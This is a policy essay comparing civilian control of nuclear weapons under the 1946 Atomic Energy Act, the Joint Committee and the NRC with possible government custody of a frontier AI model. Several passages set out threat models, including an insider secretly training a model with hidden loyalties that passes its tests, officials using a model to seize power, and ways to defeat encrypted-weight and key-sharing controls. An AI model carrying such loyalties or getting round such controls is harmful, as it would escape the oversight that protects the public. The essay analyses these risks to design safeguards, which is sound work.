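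Work on nuclear weapons follows a 1953 agreement between the Commission and the Pentagon, and a later one from 1983. The Defense Department says what it wants a weapon to do, decides whether the result is acceptable, and keeps and maintains the stockpile. The Energy Department develops and produces the warheads, takes some back each year for inspection, and dismantles retired ones. A joint body, the Nuclear Weapons Council, settles most disagreements.

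This arrangement gives civilians very little say over the use of nuclear weapons, which depends on the president's order and the locks on the weapons, but more say over which weapons exist. A service cannot build a new warhead by itself, and the money passes through the Energy Department's budget, which is controlled by different members of Congress from the Pentagon's. In the mid-2000s, those overseeing the Energy Department's budget stopped a study of a warhead for destroying deep bunkers, even though the Pentagon wanted it. The laboratory directors also report every year on whether the weapons still work, so the president does not have to rely entirely on the services' judgment of their own arsenal.

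### A command asks for the weights

Suppose Congress gave the Energy Department custody of a frontier model, and the department kept the weights on guarded computers at a national laboratory. OpenAI set a modest precedent in 2025 when it installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Suppose Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, then asked for the department's model to look for flaws in the systems behind a hostile country's air defenses. It could argue, almost word for word as Forrestal did, that its people need to know the tool they would use in a war, that divided control would cause confusion, and that there might be no time for a handover.

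The department could give the command an account, which would let officers send requests to the laboratory and receive answers while the weights stayed there. Or it could deliver a copy of the weights for the command to run on its own machines.

Bombs could be delivered a few at a time. When Truman sent nine to Guam, the Commission kept more than 400, and the Air Force could not make more itself. A single copy of the weights would give the command the whole model, and it could run as many instances as its chips allowed. It could also train the model further on its own data, after which the department would no longer know what the model could do. If the president changed his mind, the command could delete its copy, but it would be hard to prove that no other copy existed. In the eight years between the delivery of the first nine bombs and the transfer of 1959, two presidents had a chance to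 stop at each stage, but delivering the weights would skip those stages.

The department could try to recreate the removable capsule by delivering encrypted weights and releasing the key only to chips designed to keep the decrypted weights from their operators. The command could then prepare and practice, as the Air Force did with assemblies that had no cores. But the command would own the building, so the military's very capable engineers would have physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers with such access defeated several systems of this kind. Limiting the number of chips the command could use for the model would be cruder, but inspectors could check the limit by counting chips.

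The second difference is that a model is in use all the time. Nuclear weapons are used so rarely that a president can reserve every decision for himself. Cyber Command might send the model 10,000 requests a day, most of them for routine work such as translating a manual. If a civilian reviewer needed five minutes for each, the department would need more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. If software approved 99 percent of the requests and sent the rest to a person, one reviewer could almost keep up. Whoever wrote the software's rules would then have more control over the model's use than whoever guarded the servers.

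Continuous use also gives the custodian an advantage that the Commission lacked. The Commission's custodians could count bombs but learned nothing about the war plans for them. A department that ran the model would have a record of every request and could notice when a command moved from studying a foreign network to preparing an attack on it. The command would dislike this arrangement because its most secret plans would pass through another agency's computers. It would probably offer cleared officers to run the system and review the records, as the services supplied most of the staff at Site Baker. The department would be wise to refuse, or at least to keep its own people in charge of the keys and the review rules.

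Civilian custody would be hardest to maintain when the military had to act quickly. In 1953 the agencies argued over whether twelve minutes was realistic, but an attack on a computer network can do its damage in seconds, so the department would have to give some permissions in advance. It might let the command use the model freely to defend its own networks, require a civilian official's approval before the command broke into a foreign network, and leave the decision to attack another country's power grid to the president. These rules would resemble Eisenhower's advance permission for air defense and carry the same risk that a commander might interpret "defense" broadly.

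The command would also want an emergency clause. The 1956 version had a serious flaw, since the officers who wanted the weapons could declare the emergency that released them. A better clause would let the command claim wider access immediately, but end that access after a day unless a civilian official renewed it. The department could enforce this limit by closing the command's account, but once the command had its own copy of the model, the department would have to trust it to comply.

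The command's best argument for having a copy of the model is that its connection to the laboratory might fail in a war. The Joint Chiefs argued in the early 1950s that broken communications and enemy action could keep complete weapons from reaching forces in combat, and they were probably right. The department could reduce this risk by having its own staff run a second system on a military base. Eisenhower tried a similar arrangement for the largest bombs in 1955, but on ships, officers replaced the civilian custodians after about a year. The arrangement might last longer for a model because it would need staff at only a handful of sites, whereas the Commission had to staff bomber bases and ships all over the world.

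If the department refused the request, the secretary of defense could take the dispute to the president, much as the Military Liaison Committee's appeal route allowed in 1946. Lilienthal won in 1948 partly because Truman already agreed with him, but also because the laboratory that had designed the bombs worked for the Commission, and its staff knew the weapons far better than the officers did. A department that only stored a model trained by a company would lack that advantage. It would need its own engineers to tell the president whether the command needed the weights or could do the same work through an account.

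## How independent of the president the controlling body should be

Whether officers or civilians run a weapons program, someone has to settle their disagreements. The May–Johnson bill would have left most decisions to a commission of experts whom the president could not easily dismiss. The 1946 Act also protected commissioners from dismissal, but it reserved the main military decisions for the president. A government that held a frontier model would also have to choose whether experts or an elected leader should decide. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, Congress has had fewer ways to protect the experts from dismissal.

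### What the Act left to the president

Under the text that the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy had prepared, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Disagreeing with the president was not on the list. A commissioner could tell Truman that a policy was wrong and expect to keep his job, at least until his term ran out. The Act divided the final say by subject:

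| Decision | Who had the last word |
|---|---|
| How much fissile material to produce each year | The president |
| Whether to make bombs | The president, whose consent the Commission needed |
| Whether to deliver bombs to the services | The president |
| A dispute with the services over a military application | The president, if the Secretary of War or the Navy took it to him |
| Which new substances to treat as fissile material | The Commission |
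| Which new substances to control in the same way as uranium ore | The Commission, with the president's approval |
| Who received material for research | The Commission |

The commissioners were most independent of the president in work that resembled a regulator's or a research foundation's, and least independent in making weapons. This answered the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists' complaint that nobody could hold the May–Johnson commission responsible for its policy, because voters could blame the president if the country built too many or too few bombs.

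Protection from dismissal still let the commissioners give unwelcome advice. Three of the five opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Truman overruled them without firing anyone. But the protection did not make them willing to defy a president, even on matters outside weapons. In 1954 Eisenhower directed the Commission to sign a contract with two private utilities for a power plant near Memphis. Most of the commissioners had objected because the plant had little to do with atomic energy, but the Commission complied.

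### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress had used the same three grounds for removal since 1887, including for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without citing any of these grounds. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court had held in 1926 that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, but in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it unanimously sided with the executor. The justices reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because it filled in the details of laws, as a legislature does, and judged cases, as a court does.

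The Atomic Energy Commission fitted this reasoning badly because it made bombs with the president's consent, which is clearly executive work. In 1947 a president could have argued that Congress had no right to stop him from firing a commissioner, but none seems to have tried.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. In March 2025 Trump had fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, telling them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, so anyone who uses it on the president's behalf must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. Writing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing companies all count as executive power. Roberts added that an agency independent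 of the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to depend more on Congress. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered for the dissenters that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the understanding that their members were protected from removal, and she named nuclear energy among the subjects they had kept away from party politics. She also pointed out that other safeguards weaken without this protection. For example, a law that divides a commission's seats between the parties means little if the president can fire everyone from the other party.

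The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will, although the Court formally ruled only on the FTC. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that law professors are divided on this. Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond sees no remaining legal doctrine that would protect an energy regulator. Ari Peskoe of Harvard notes that the ruling does not expressly end such protections, so another commissioner might still go to court. Within two weeks of the ruling, Trump had removed the members of the Election Assistance Commission over voter identification and security, according to *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (Turley, 2026).

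The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, the Court kept Trump from removing Fed governor Lisa Cook. The Congressional Research Service says the justices upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. On either account, a new AI commission could hardly claim the same history.

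A commission that held a frontier model and decided how to use it would exercise executive power by almost any definition. Even the dissenters might not have fully protected its independence, since Sotomayor wrote that the Court could still step in if Congress kept a president from carrying out his duties in war or foreign affairs. The ruling leaves more room for a body that only tests models and reports what it finds. Roberts distinguished enforcing the law from investigating and informing, and said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work.

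Roberts also argued that when a president controls the agencies, people know whom to blame for the agencies' mistakes and can vote accordingly. This argument applies well to the FTC, which announces its rules and lawsuits, but it is weaker for a classified AI program, because voters cannot punish a president for decisions they never hear about.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the Atomic Energy Commission's job of regulating civilian reactors in 1975. It has five members, and its governing statute lists the same three grounds for removing them. Until 2025 it wrote its safety rules without White House interference.

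That February, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to a White House office for review. NPR (2025) called this a radical departure for the NRC, historically among the most independent agencies. Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that the president decides if the agency and the reviewers cannot agree. Under the 1946 Act, disputes over military applications could also go to the president. The White House has reviewed matters as routine as NRC license fees and certificates for casks that store nuclear waste.

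In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set deadlines for approving reactors. On June 13 the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, to say that his position was terminated. Hanson said he had been fired without cause, while a White House spokeswoman said organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (NPR, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before.

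The Energy Department gained influence too, although Congress had separated the agency that promotes nuclear power from the one that regulates it. At a meeting in Idaho that summer, a department lawyer, Seth Cohen, told officials to assume that the NRC would do whatever they told it to. He also sat on the committee that steered the NRC's reorganization. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that his agency did not rubber-stamp anything. By February 2026, more than 400 people had left the NRC since Trump took office, and fewer than 60 had joined.

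The changes have serious defenders. Many people in both parties thought the NRC was too slow, and Congress had already told it in a 2024 law not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Its rules were written for very large reactors, so some make little sense for small ones buried underground. Ho Nieh became chairman in January 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *Nieh sworn in to NRC* (2025) describes him as bringing extensive experience to the commission. In *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026), he defends the commission's autonomy while saying that rising demand for power requires faster licensing.

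But presidential control has not always made the agency faster. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, and it was still under White House review the following February. Nobody can yet say whether reactors will be less safe. In a September 2026 letter to Nieh, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the writers counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of these changes, including a proposal to stop requiring plants to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

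Most of this happened while *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. The president could change the NRC's policy by reviewing its rules, replacing its senior staff and reorganizing its work, and a fired commissioner would have needed a long lawsuit to get his job back. Even before the Court's ruling, Congress would have had to protect much more than the commissioners' jobs to make an AI commission independent.

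### A leader who needs fewer people

Presidential control of a frontier model carries a danger that presidential control of bombs did not. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Today, anyone who tries this needs the cooperation of many people, including officers, police, lawyers and payroll clerks, any of whom can refuse, delay or talk to a reporter. If AI systems that obeyed only the leader did this work instead, the leader would no longer need these people's cooperation.

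South Korea shows how much this cooperation can matter. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building. The soldiers held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, which was over about six hours after it began.

An illegal order is more likely to be refused or exposed when it has to pass through more people. Suppose it has to pass through 100 people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6 percent. With ten people, it is about 60 percent. In reality people watch one another, so they are more likely to obey together or refuse together, and one refusal may not be enough to stop the order. But if a leader can do without most of these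 people, there are still fewer chances to stop the order.

Davidson and his colleagues describe two other routes. Someone inside an AI project could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass its tests and later be installed in military systems. Or a few officials could keep the best model for themselves and use its hacking, persuasion and planning abilities to gain power gradually. Neither route requires the plotter to be president, and the head of an AI company or a government laboratory might be better placed for both.

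One objection is that force is still largely physical. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and a president could not replace them with machines quickly or in secret. Davidson and his colleagues could reply that a plotter might not need to replace most soldiers. A system that wrote orders, controlled communications and watched for dissent could replace the headquarters staff who are best placed to notice that something is wrong. Soldiers in the street could still refuse orders, as they did in Seoul, so the danger depends heavily on how much of the fighting and policing machines can do.

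Another objection is that presidents do not control every institution that could resist them. States have their own police and run elections, and federal judges serve for life. These institutions are a real obstacle in the United States, though courts rely on other people to carry out their judgments. Critics can also argue that AI would help people resist a president, since a judge's staff or a newspaper could use it to find illegal orders. This is plausible if they have models about as good as the president's, but a state monopoly on frontier AI would make it much less likely that they do.

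Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about how power works and gives little basis for estimating how likely one is. It is still a strong reason to care who can instruct a state-held model, because the safeguards would have to exist before anyone knew whether a particular president would abuse the model.

### An agency that no voter can remove

The May–Johnson bill took roughly the approach of giving control to experts whom the president could not fire, and its critics' objection applies with more force to AI. If the commissioners had sole control of a system that could plan, hack and persuade better than anyone else, voters could not dismiss them, and the president might be unable to make them obey. The second and third routes to a coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe would both be open to them.

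Officials who have no legal protection can also become hard to remove. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until his death in 1972. Any president could have fired him, but several were reportedly afraid of what he had in his files. The head of an AI agency might know far more about politicians than Hoover did, and the government might depend on the agency's model for its daily work.

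Experts also have no special authority on many of the questions they would face. An engineer can estimate how often a model will misidentify a target, but elected officials have a better claim to decide whether that error rate is acceptable in a war, because the answer depends on what the country is fighting for and which risks its people will bear. Engineers should still be able to report the error rate without losing their jobs, and this is the part of independence that the 1946 Act protected best.

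### One dispute on the 1946 route

Suppose Congress copied the 1946 Act for AI. Five commissioners hold a frontier model, and a liaison committee represents the armed forces. The Army wants to use the model to plan and direct troops during emergencies inside the United States, work that 400 staff officers do now. The commissioners run 1,000 simulated emergencies and find that the model drafted illegal orders in 30 of them when someone with a commander's password asked it to. They vote three to two to withhold the model until engineers fix the problem.

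The liaison committee would call this a military application and recommend in writing that the Commission release the model. If the commissioners still refused, the officers could appeal to the secretary of defense, who has replaced the two secretaries of 1946 and could take the case to the president.

This procedure has advantages. The Army could not simply take the model, and a civilian secretary would have to sign the request. The commissioners' test results would be in the written record by the time the case reached the White House. But the 1946 Act did not require the president to hear the Commission before deciding or to explain his decision, and Truman heard both sides of the 1948 custody dispute by choice.

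Suppose the president orders the release and the three commissioners refuse. Under the 1946 text, he could plausibly have called that neglect of duty and removed them, since the law made his decision final. Today he probably would not need a reason. If he fired all three, the remaining two would fall short of the Act's quorum of three, so the Commission could not make decisions until the Senate confirmed a new member. The deployment could still go ahead if the law also let the president order delivery directly, as the 1946 Act did with bombs.

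The outcome is worse if the idea of replacing the 400 officers came from the president, who would then be both the commissioners' only opponent and their judge. The senators of 1946 were mainly trying to keep the armed services and a civilian agency under an elected president. Their appeal route suited that purpose, but it gave nobody a way to appeal against the president himself. This gap mattered less with bombs, because a president could not use them to run the government without its staff.

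### Boards, keyholders and published rules

Several proposals would let more people check a president's control of the model. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. She would have Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

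Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends reports to the project's leaders regularly, after large increases in computing, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, she suggests copying a system the government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system would help a president who wanted to prevent an accident, but it would be of little use if the president was misusing the model, although she does include internal power grabs among the situations the project should plan for.

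After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of her board. The NRC's experience suggests that a channel for dissent works only if people feel safe using it. Its staff have a formal process for disagreeing with a decision, but one official told ProPublica that colleagues think twice before raising anything the White House or the industry might dislike.

Congress could make dismissals less useful to the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes, combined with the Senate's power over appointments. Suppose a law required four of five commissioners to approve any new use of the model, and two refused. If the president fired both, only three would remain, and he would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement before the commission could approve the use. The same law could let a single commissioner order a short pause,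 since stopping a model by mistake usually does less harm than starting one.

This arrangement would hinder a president acting alone, but not one whose party controlled the Senate and did what he wanted. It would also let two stubborn commissioners block an urgently needed use, such as defending hospitals from a cyberattack. Congress would therefore have to allow temporary emergency use, and a president could abuse that exception. The Court might also object to a voting rule that restricted how a president used a military system in war.

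Engineers could enforce such a vote by encrypting the model weights and dividing the key among five people so that any three can unlock the weights. In the standard method, they hide the key as one point on a curve that takes three points to determine, and give each person a different point. Three people can work out the curve and find the key, while two learn nothing about it. Engineers can raise the threshold to four if the law requires four votes.

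Keys control when someone loads the model, but it may then run for months. The keyholders would therefore also have to approve any further training and changes to the model's permissions, and the computers would have to reject changes that lacked their signatures. Someone who controlled the building might still get around this, as could a military command with its own copy of the weights. Five keyholders also offer little more protection than one if the president can quickly replace them all. Giving a key to a senator or a judge would spread power more widely, but the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not carry out the laws itself, so it would probably strike down a senator's veto.

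Davidson and his colleagues rely more on rules for the model itself. They want AI projects to forbid uses that would help someone seize power, enforce those rules, and check their models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control everything. If the rules were public, anyone could see whether the model was supposed to obey the president personally or only lawful orders given through the proper office.

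Publishing the rules would be easy and useful, but outsiders would also need to know that the model followed them. Inspectors could test a copy and record its digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's weights that would change if anyone altered a single weight. They could later check that the system in use had the same fingerprint. Their tests might still miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances, because nobody can try every possible instruction.

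Such rules also require the model to recognize an illegal order, which can be very hard. An order to help arrest the members of a court is an easy case, and the model should refuse it. But American law lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies, and lawyers often disagree about whether a particular case qualifies. If the model refused whenever it was unsure, its designers would in effect have overruled an elected president, and if it always obeyed, the rule would be worthless. A better rule would have the model stop in doubtful cases and send the order to several designated officials, who would have to approve it under their own names. This would restore some of the need for human agreement that the model had removed, as long as the president could not have the model retrained to skip the step.

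## How Congress and the public could check a secret agency

Rules about who may approve an AI model's use offer little protection if a president can quietly have engineers change the model, so someone outside the executive branch has to be able to find out about such changes. The 1946 Act assigned oversight of the atomic program to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the Joint Committee), whose members could see secrets that the public and most of Congress could not. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. In late 2026, several senators proposed a new committee for AI, and one of them cited the Joint Committee as the example she was following.

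### What the Joint Committee could do

The Joint Committee had nine members from each house, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could also write legislation. Both houses had to send it any bill that mainly concerned atomic energy, and its members then steered the same text through both chambers. If the House and Senate passed different versions, committee members usually negotiated the compromise too, so other committees had little chance to rewrite its bills.

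The word "currently" was important in the Commission's duty to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". Congressional committees often hear about an agency's decision only afterward, when they can do little except complain or cut the budget. The Joint Committee's members expected to hear about plans too, so they could object before the Commission committed itself.

Congress expanded the committee's powers in 1954. The Defense Department also had to keep the committee informed about its atomic work. The committee had to receive agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries at least thirty days before they took effect. The Commission could get money for new plants only after Congress authorized them in a law that the committee would write. In 1963 Congress extended this rule to the Commission's whole budget. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green, who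 had been a lawyer for the Commission, and Alan Rosenthal called the committee "probably the most powerful Congressional committee in the history of the nation".

### The agreement Congress had not seen

The senators who wrote the 1946 Act did not know about promises that President Roosevelt had made to Britain. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their atomic work. They also agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without mutual consent. A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Roosevelt never sent either document to the Senate as a treaty.

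Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had served on the committee that carried out the Quebec Agreement, testified for the May–Johnson bill in October 1945. The agreement was still secret, and Congress did not learn its terms for another year and a half, after it had passed the ban on atomic exchanges that shut Britain out. American officials could not even find their copy of the Hyde Park document, which someone had filed with naval papers, apparently because the project's British code name, Tube Alloys, sounded like ship equipment.

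Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, told the Joint Committee about the Quebec terms in a closed session in May 1947. Arthur Vandenberg and the committee's chairman, Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, were appalled that a foreign government could veto the use of American bombs. Vandenberg called the arrangement "astounding" and "unthinkable". The two senators linked the matter to the economic aid Britain badly needed, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto in return for limited technical cooperation.

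Churchill later said McMahon told him there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement. McMahon may have been exaggerating out of politeness, since the House of 1946 was unwilling to share secrets with anyone. But the senators could at least have written an exception for Britain, or asked Truman to renegotiate the agreement first.

In 1946, legislators knew too little about the atomic program to see that their law would break a president's promise. A Congress that legislated on frontier AI could make the same mistake if most members did not know what the NSA had asked of the AI companies. Critics of the Joint Committee usually complained instead that its members were too close to the atomic program.

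### How the overseers became partners

The Joint Committee's access led to some improvements. On a trip in 1960, some of its members found American bombs on allied aircraft, and they then pressed for locks on the weapons. Chet Holifield of California led the trip, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, went as an adviser. Legislators without clearances could not have inspected the bombs, and without a physicist they might not have known what to recommend.

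Green and Rosenthal gave their book the subtitle *The Integration of Powers* because committee members took part in decisions that presidents and agencies usually make alone. Members who had helped make a policy were badly placed to criticize it later. Committee members also tended to push for more fissile material and more bombs. McMahon lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and in 1951 he proposed increasing spending on atomic weapons from about $1 billion a year to $6 billion. The pressure continued under chairmen from both parties.

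The committee often fought the Commission, so "capture" is a slightly misleading word if it means that the Commission won over its overseers. In 1949 Hickenlooper accused David Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement", partly because a laboratory near Chicago could not account for a few grams of uranium-235 and because a communist student had received a Commission fellowship. The committee's majority cleared Lilienthal after months of hearings. In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently left as the committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance the next year.

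Both men accused the Commission or its advisers of lax security or disloyalty. Members were much less likely to ask whether the country was making too many bombs or whether the program was hurting people living nearby.

Local interests help explain this. In 1975 ten of the committee's eighteen members came from Washington, New Mexico, California, Tennessee and Illinois, all of which had large atomic laboratories or plants. One of them, Mike McCormack, had worked as a scientist at Hanford. Such members often knew the subject better than their colleagues, but they also had an interest in protecting jobs in their home states. Holifield served on the committee for 28 years and Melvin Price of Illinois for more than 30, long enough to become experts and grow attached to the program. Because of the secrecy, few others in Congress knew enough to challenge them.

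In its first years the committee did not ask the Commission how many bombs the country had, because members feared a leak. They had some reason to worry. On November 1, 1949, Edwin Johnson, a committee member and the Senate sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, said on television that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Truman was furious, but Johnson's remark was one of the few ways the public could have learned about the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to develop it.

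### What a civilian agency kept from the public

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the atomic program injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium so they could set safe limits for plant workers. Almost none of the patients knew what the doctors were giving them. The Army started these experiments, but the last injection took place after the Commission had taken over.

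On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood, an Army engineer working for the Commission, sent its Oak Ridge office a memorandum titled "Medical Experiments on Humans". He told the office not to release any document about such experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents as secret. He gave no military reason. The restricted data rule did not explain the secrecy, because the records would not have helped anyone build a bomb.

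That same year Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, wrote two letters requiring doctors to get patients' consent to experiments. One used the phrase "informed consent", which was then very rare. Civilian leaders had adopted this rule in private while their own staff hid experiments that had violated it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, published these documents but found little evidence that the rule had reached many of the doctors it covered. If the Commission had published the rule in 1947, patients could have insisted on it.

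The Joint Committee had the legal right to see the records, but its members would have had to know there was something to ask about. A House subcommittee with no special right to see atomic secrets described the experiments in a 1986 report. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter in Albuquerque, identified several of the patients. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people.

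The Commission also controlled much of what the public knew about fallout, the radioactive dust from weapons tests. From 1951 to 1962 the government set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada. In the spring of 1953, about 4,400 sheep died near Cedar City, Utah, downwind of the test site. The Commission publicly blamed poor feeding, although some veterinarians who examined the animals had suspected radiation. The ranchers sued, and a judge ruled against them in 1956. In 1982 he found that government lawyers and witnesses had deceived him, but an appeals court reversed that finding.

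The Commission's records show why it was a poor judge of its own tests. When the commissioners discussed fallout on nearby towns at a meeting in February 1955, Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests." Murray was a civilian, and so was Gordon Dean, who wrote in his diary in May 1953 that Eisenhower wanted to keep the public confused about fission and fusion. An elected president had the last word, and the arrangement met most of the usual definitions of civilian control, but people in Utah still could not get an honest answer about the risk.

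The Joint Committee was useful here, though late. In 1957 Holifield held long public hearings on fallout, heard from dozens of scientists, and afterward complained that the Commission habitually played down the danger. Scientists outside the government could also check the Commission's statements because the fallout reached them. Starting in 1958, volunteers in St. Louis collected about 300,000 baby teeth and had them tested for strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth as it does calcium. Strontium-90 levels in the teeth rose as testing increased. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. In 1998 a scientific panel estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would eventually cause between 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer.

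Independent scientists could measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests by collecting baby teeth. They would need the government's permission to test a model in a guarded data center, because a model can do harm without leaving any trace that an outsider could connect to it.

### Promoting and regulating reactors

The 1954 Act told the Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. Two years later, a group of utilities asked for permission to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's safety advisers wrote that they did not know enough to be confident the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The Commission kept their letter confidential and issued the construction permit in August 1956.

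The Joint Committee learned about the letter because Murray, who disagreed with the other commissioners about it, mentioned it to members of Congress. Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, offered to let the committee see it in confidence. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who chaired the committee, refused because he could not have used a letter he had promised to keep secret. In 1957 Congress made the safety advisers a permanent body by law, required public hearings on reactor licenses, and ordered the Commission to publish the advisers' reports. In 1966 some of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted, though no one was hurt.

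The same 1957 law, the Price–Anderson Act, also helped the industry by capping total payments by companies and the government at $560 million per accident. A study for the Commission that year had estimated that the worst accident it examined would cause $7 billion in damage, though it rated such an accident extremely unlikely. No utility would have built a reactor without some limit, but the committee that checked on reactor safety had also become the industry's main supporter in Congress.

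When the insurance law came up for renewal in 1965, the Commission updated the study and got worse results, including a case with up to 45,000 deaths. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, told the committee only that the damage would be no less than in the earlier study and might be substantially more. Congress renewed the law for ten years. The Commission did not release the working papers until 1973, after critics invoked the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that lets anyone ask for government records.

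The conflict also affected safety research, because until 1973 the division that developed new reactors controlled its funding. The division's main project was the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, and engineers who wanted to test the emergency cooling of ordinary reactors had to compete with it for money. Safety could suffer even if the division's managers acted in good faith, because spending on those tests left less for the project others would judge them by.

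The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974, abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons. In January 1977 the House took away the legislative power of the Joint Committee, which had overseen the Atomic Energy Commission. Both houses abolished the committee that August and divided its subjects among other committees.

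The separation did not extend to the weapons plants, where the agency that made warheads still judged most of its own safety. In 1989 FBI agents looking for evidence of environmental crimes raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor later pleaded guilty. Congress had created an outside safety board for such plants in 1988, but the board could only make recommendations. If a government held a frontier model for military use, the arrangement at Rocky Flats would be a closer precedent than the one for civilian reactors.

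### The committees proposed for AI

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called in September 2026 for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI because he thought Congress was falling behind the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Congress usually creates a select committee for one task, and many can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor.

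The idea gained support after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to be majority leader. He suggested a select committee to complement the existing ones, with enough "power and resources" to keep up with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He added that it would help present Democrats as the party Americans trust. That partisan argument is a poor basis for a committee that would need Republican help to get information from a Republican administration.

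Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee that would hear from a range of experts and draft legislation. He would also strengthen the existing committees and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995. Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026). This is in effect an argument against waiting for a new committee, since the existing ones already have staff and can write bills. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described the disagreement as being over how best to set up guardrails fast.

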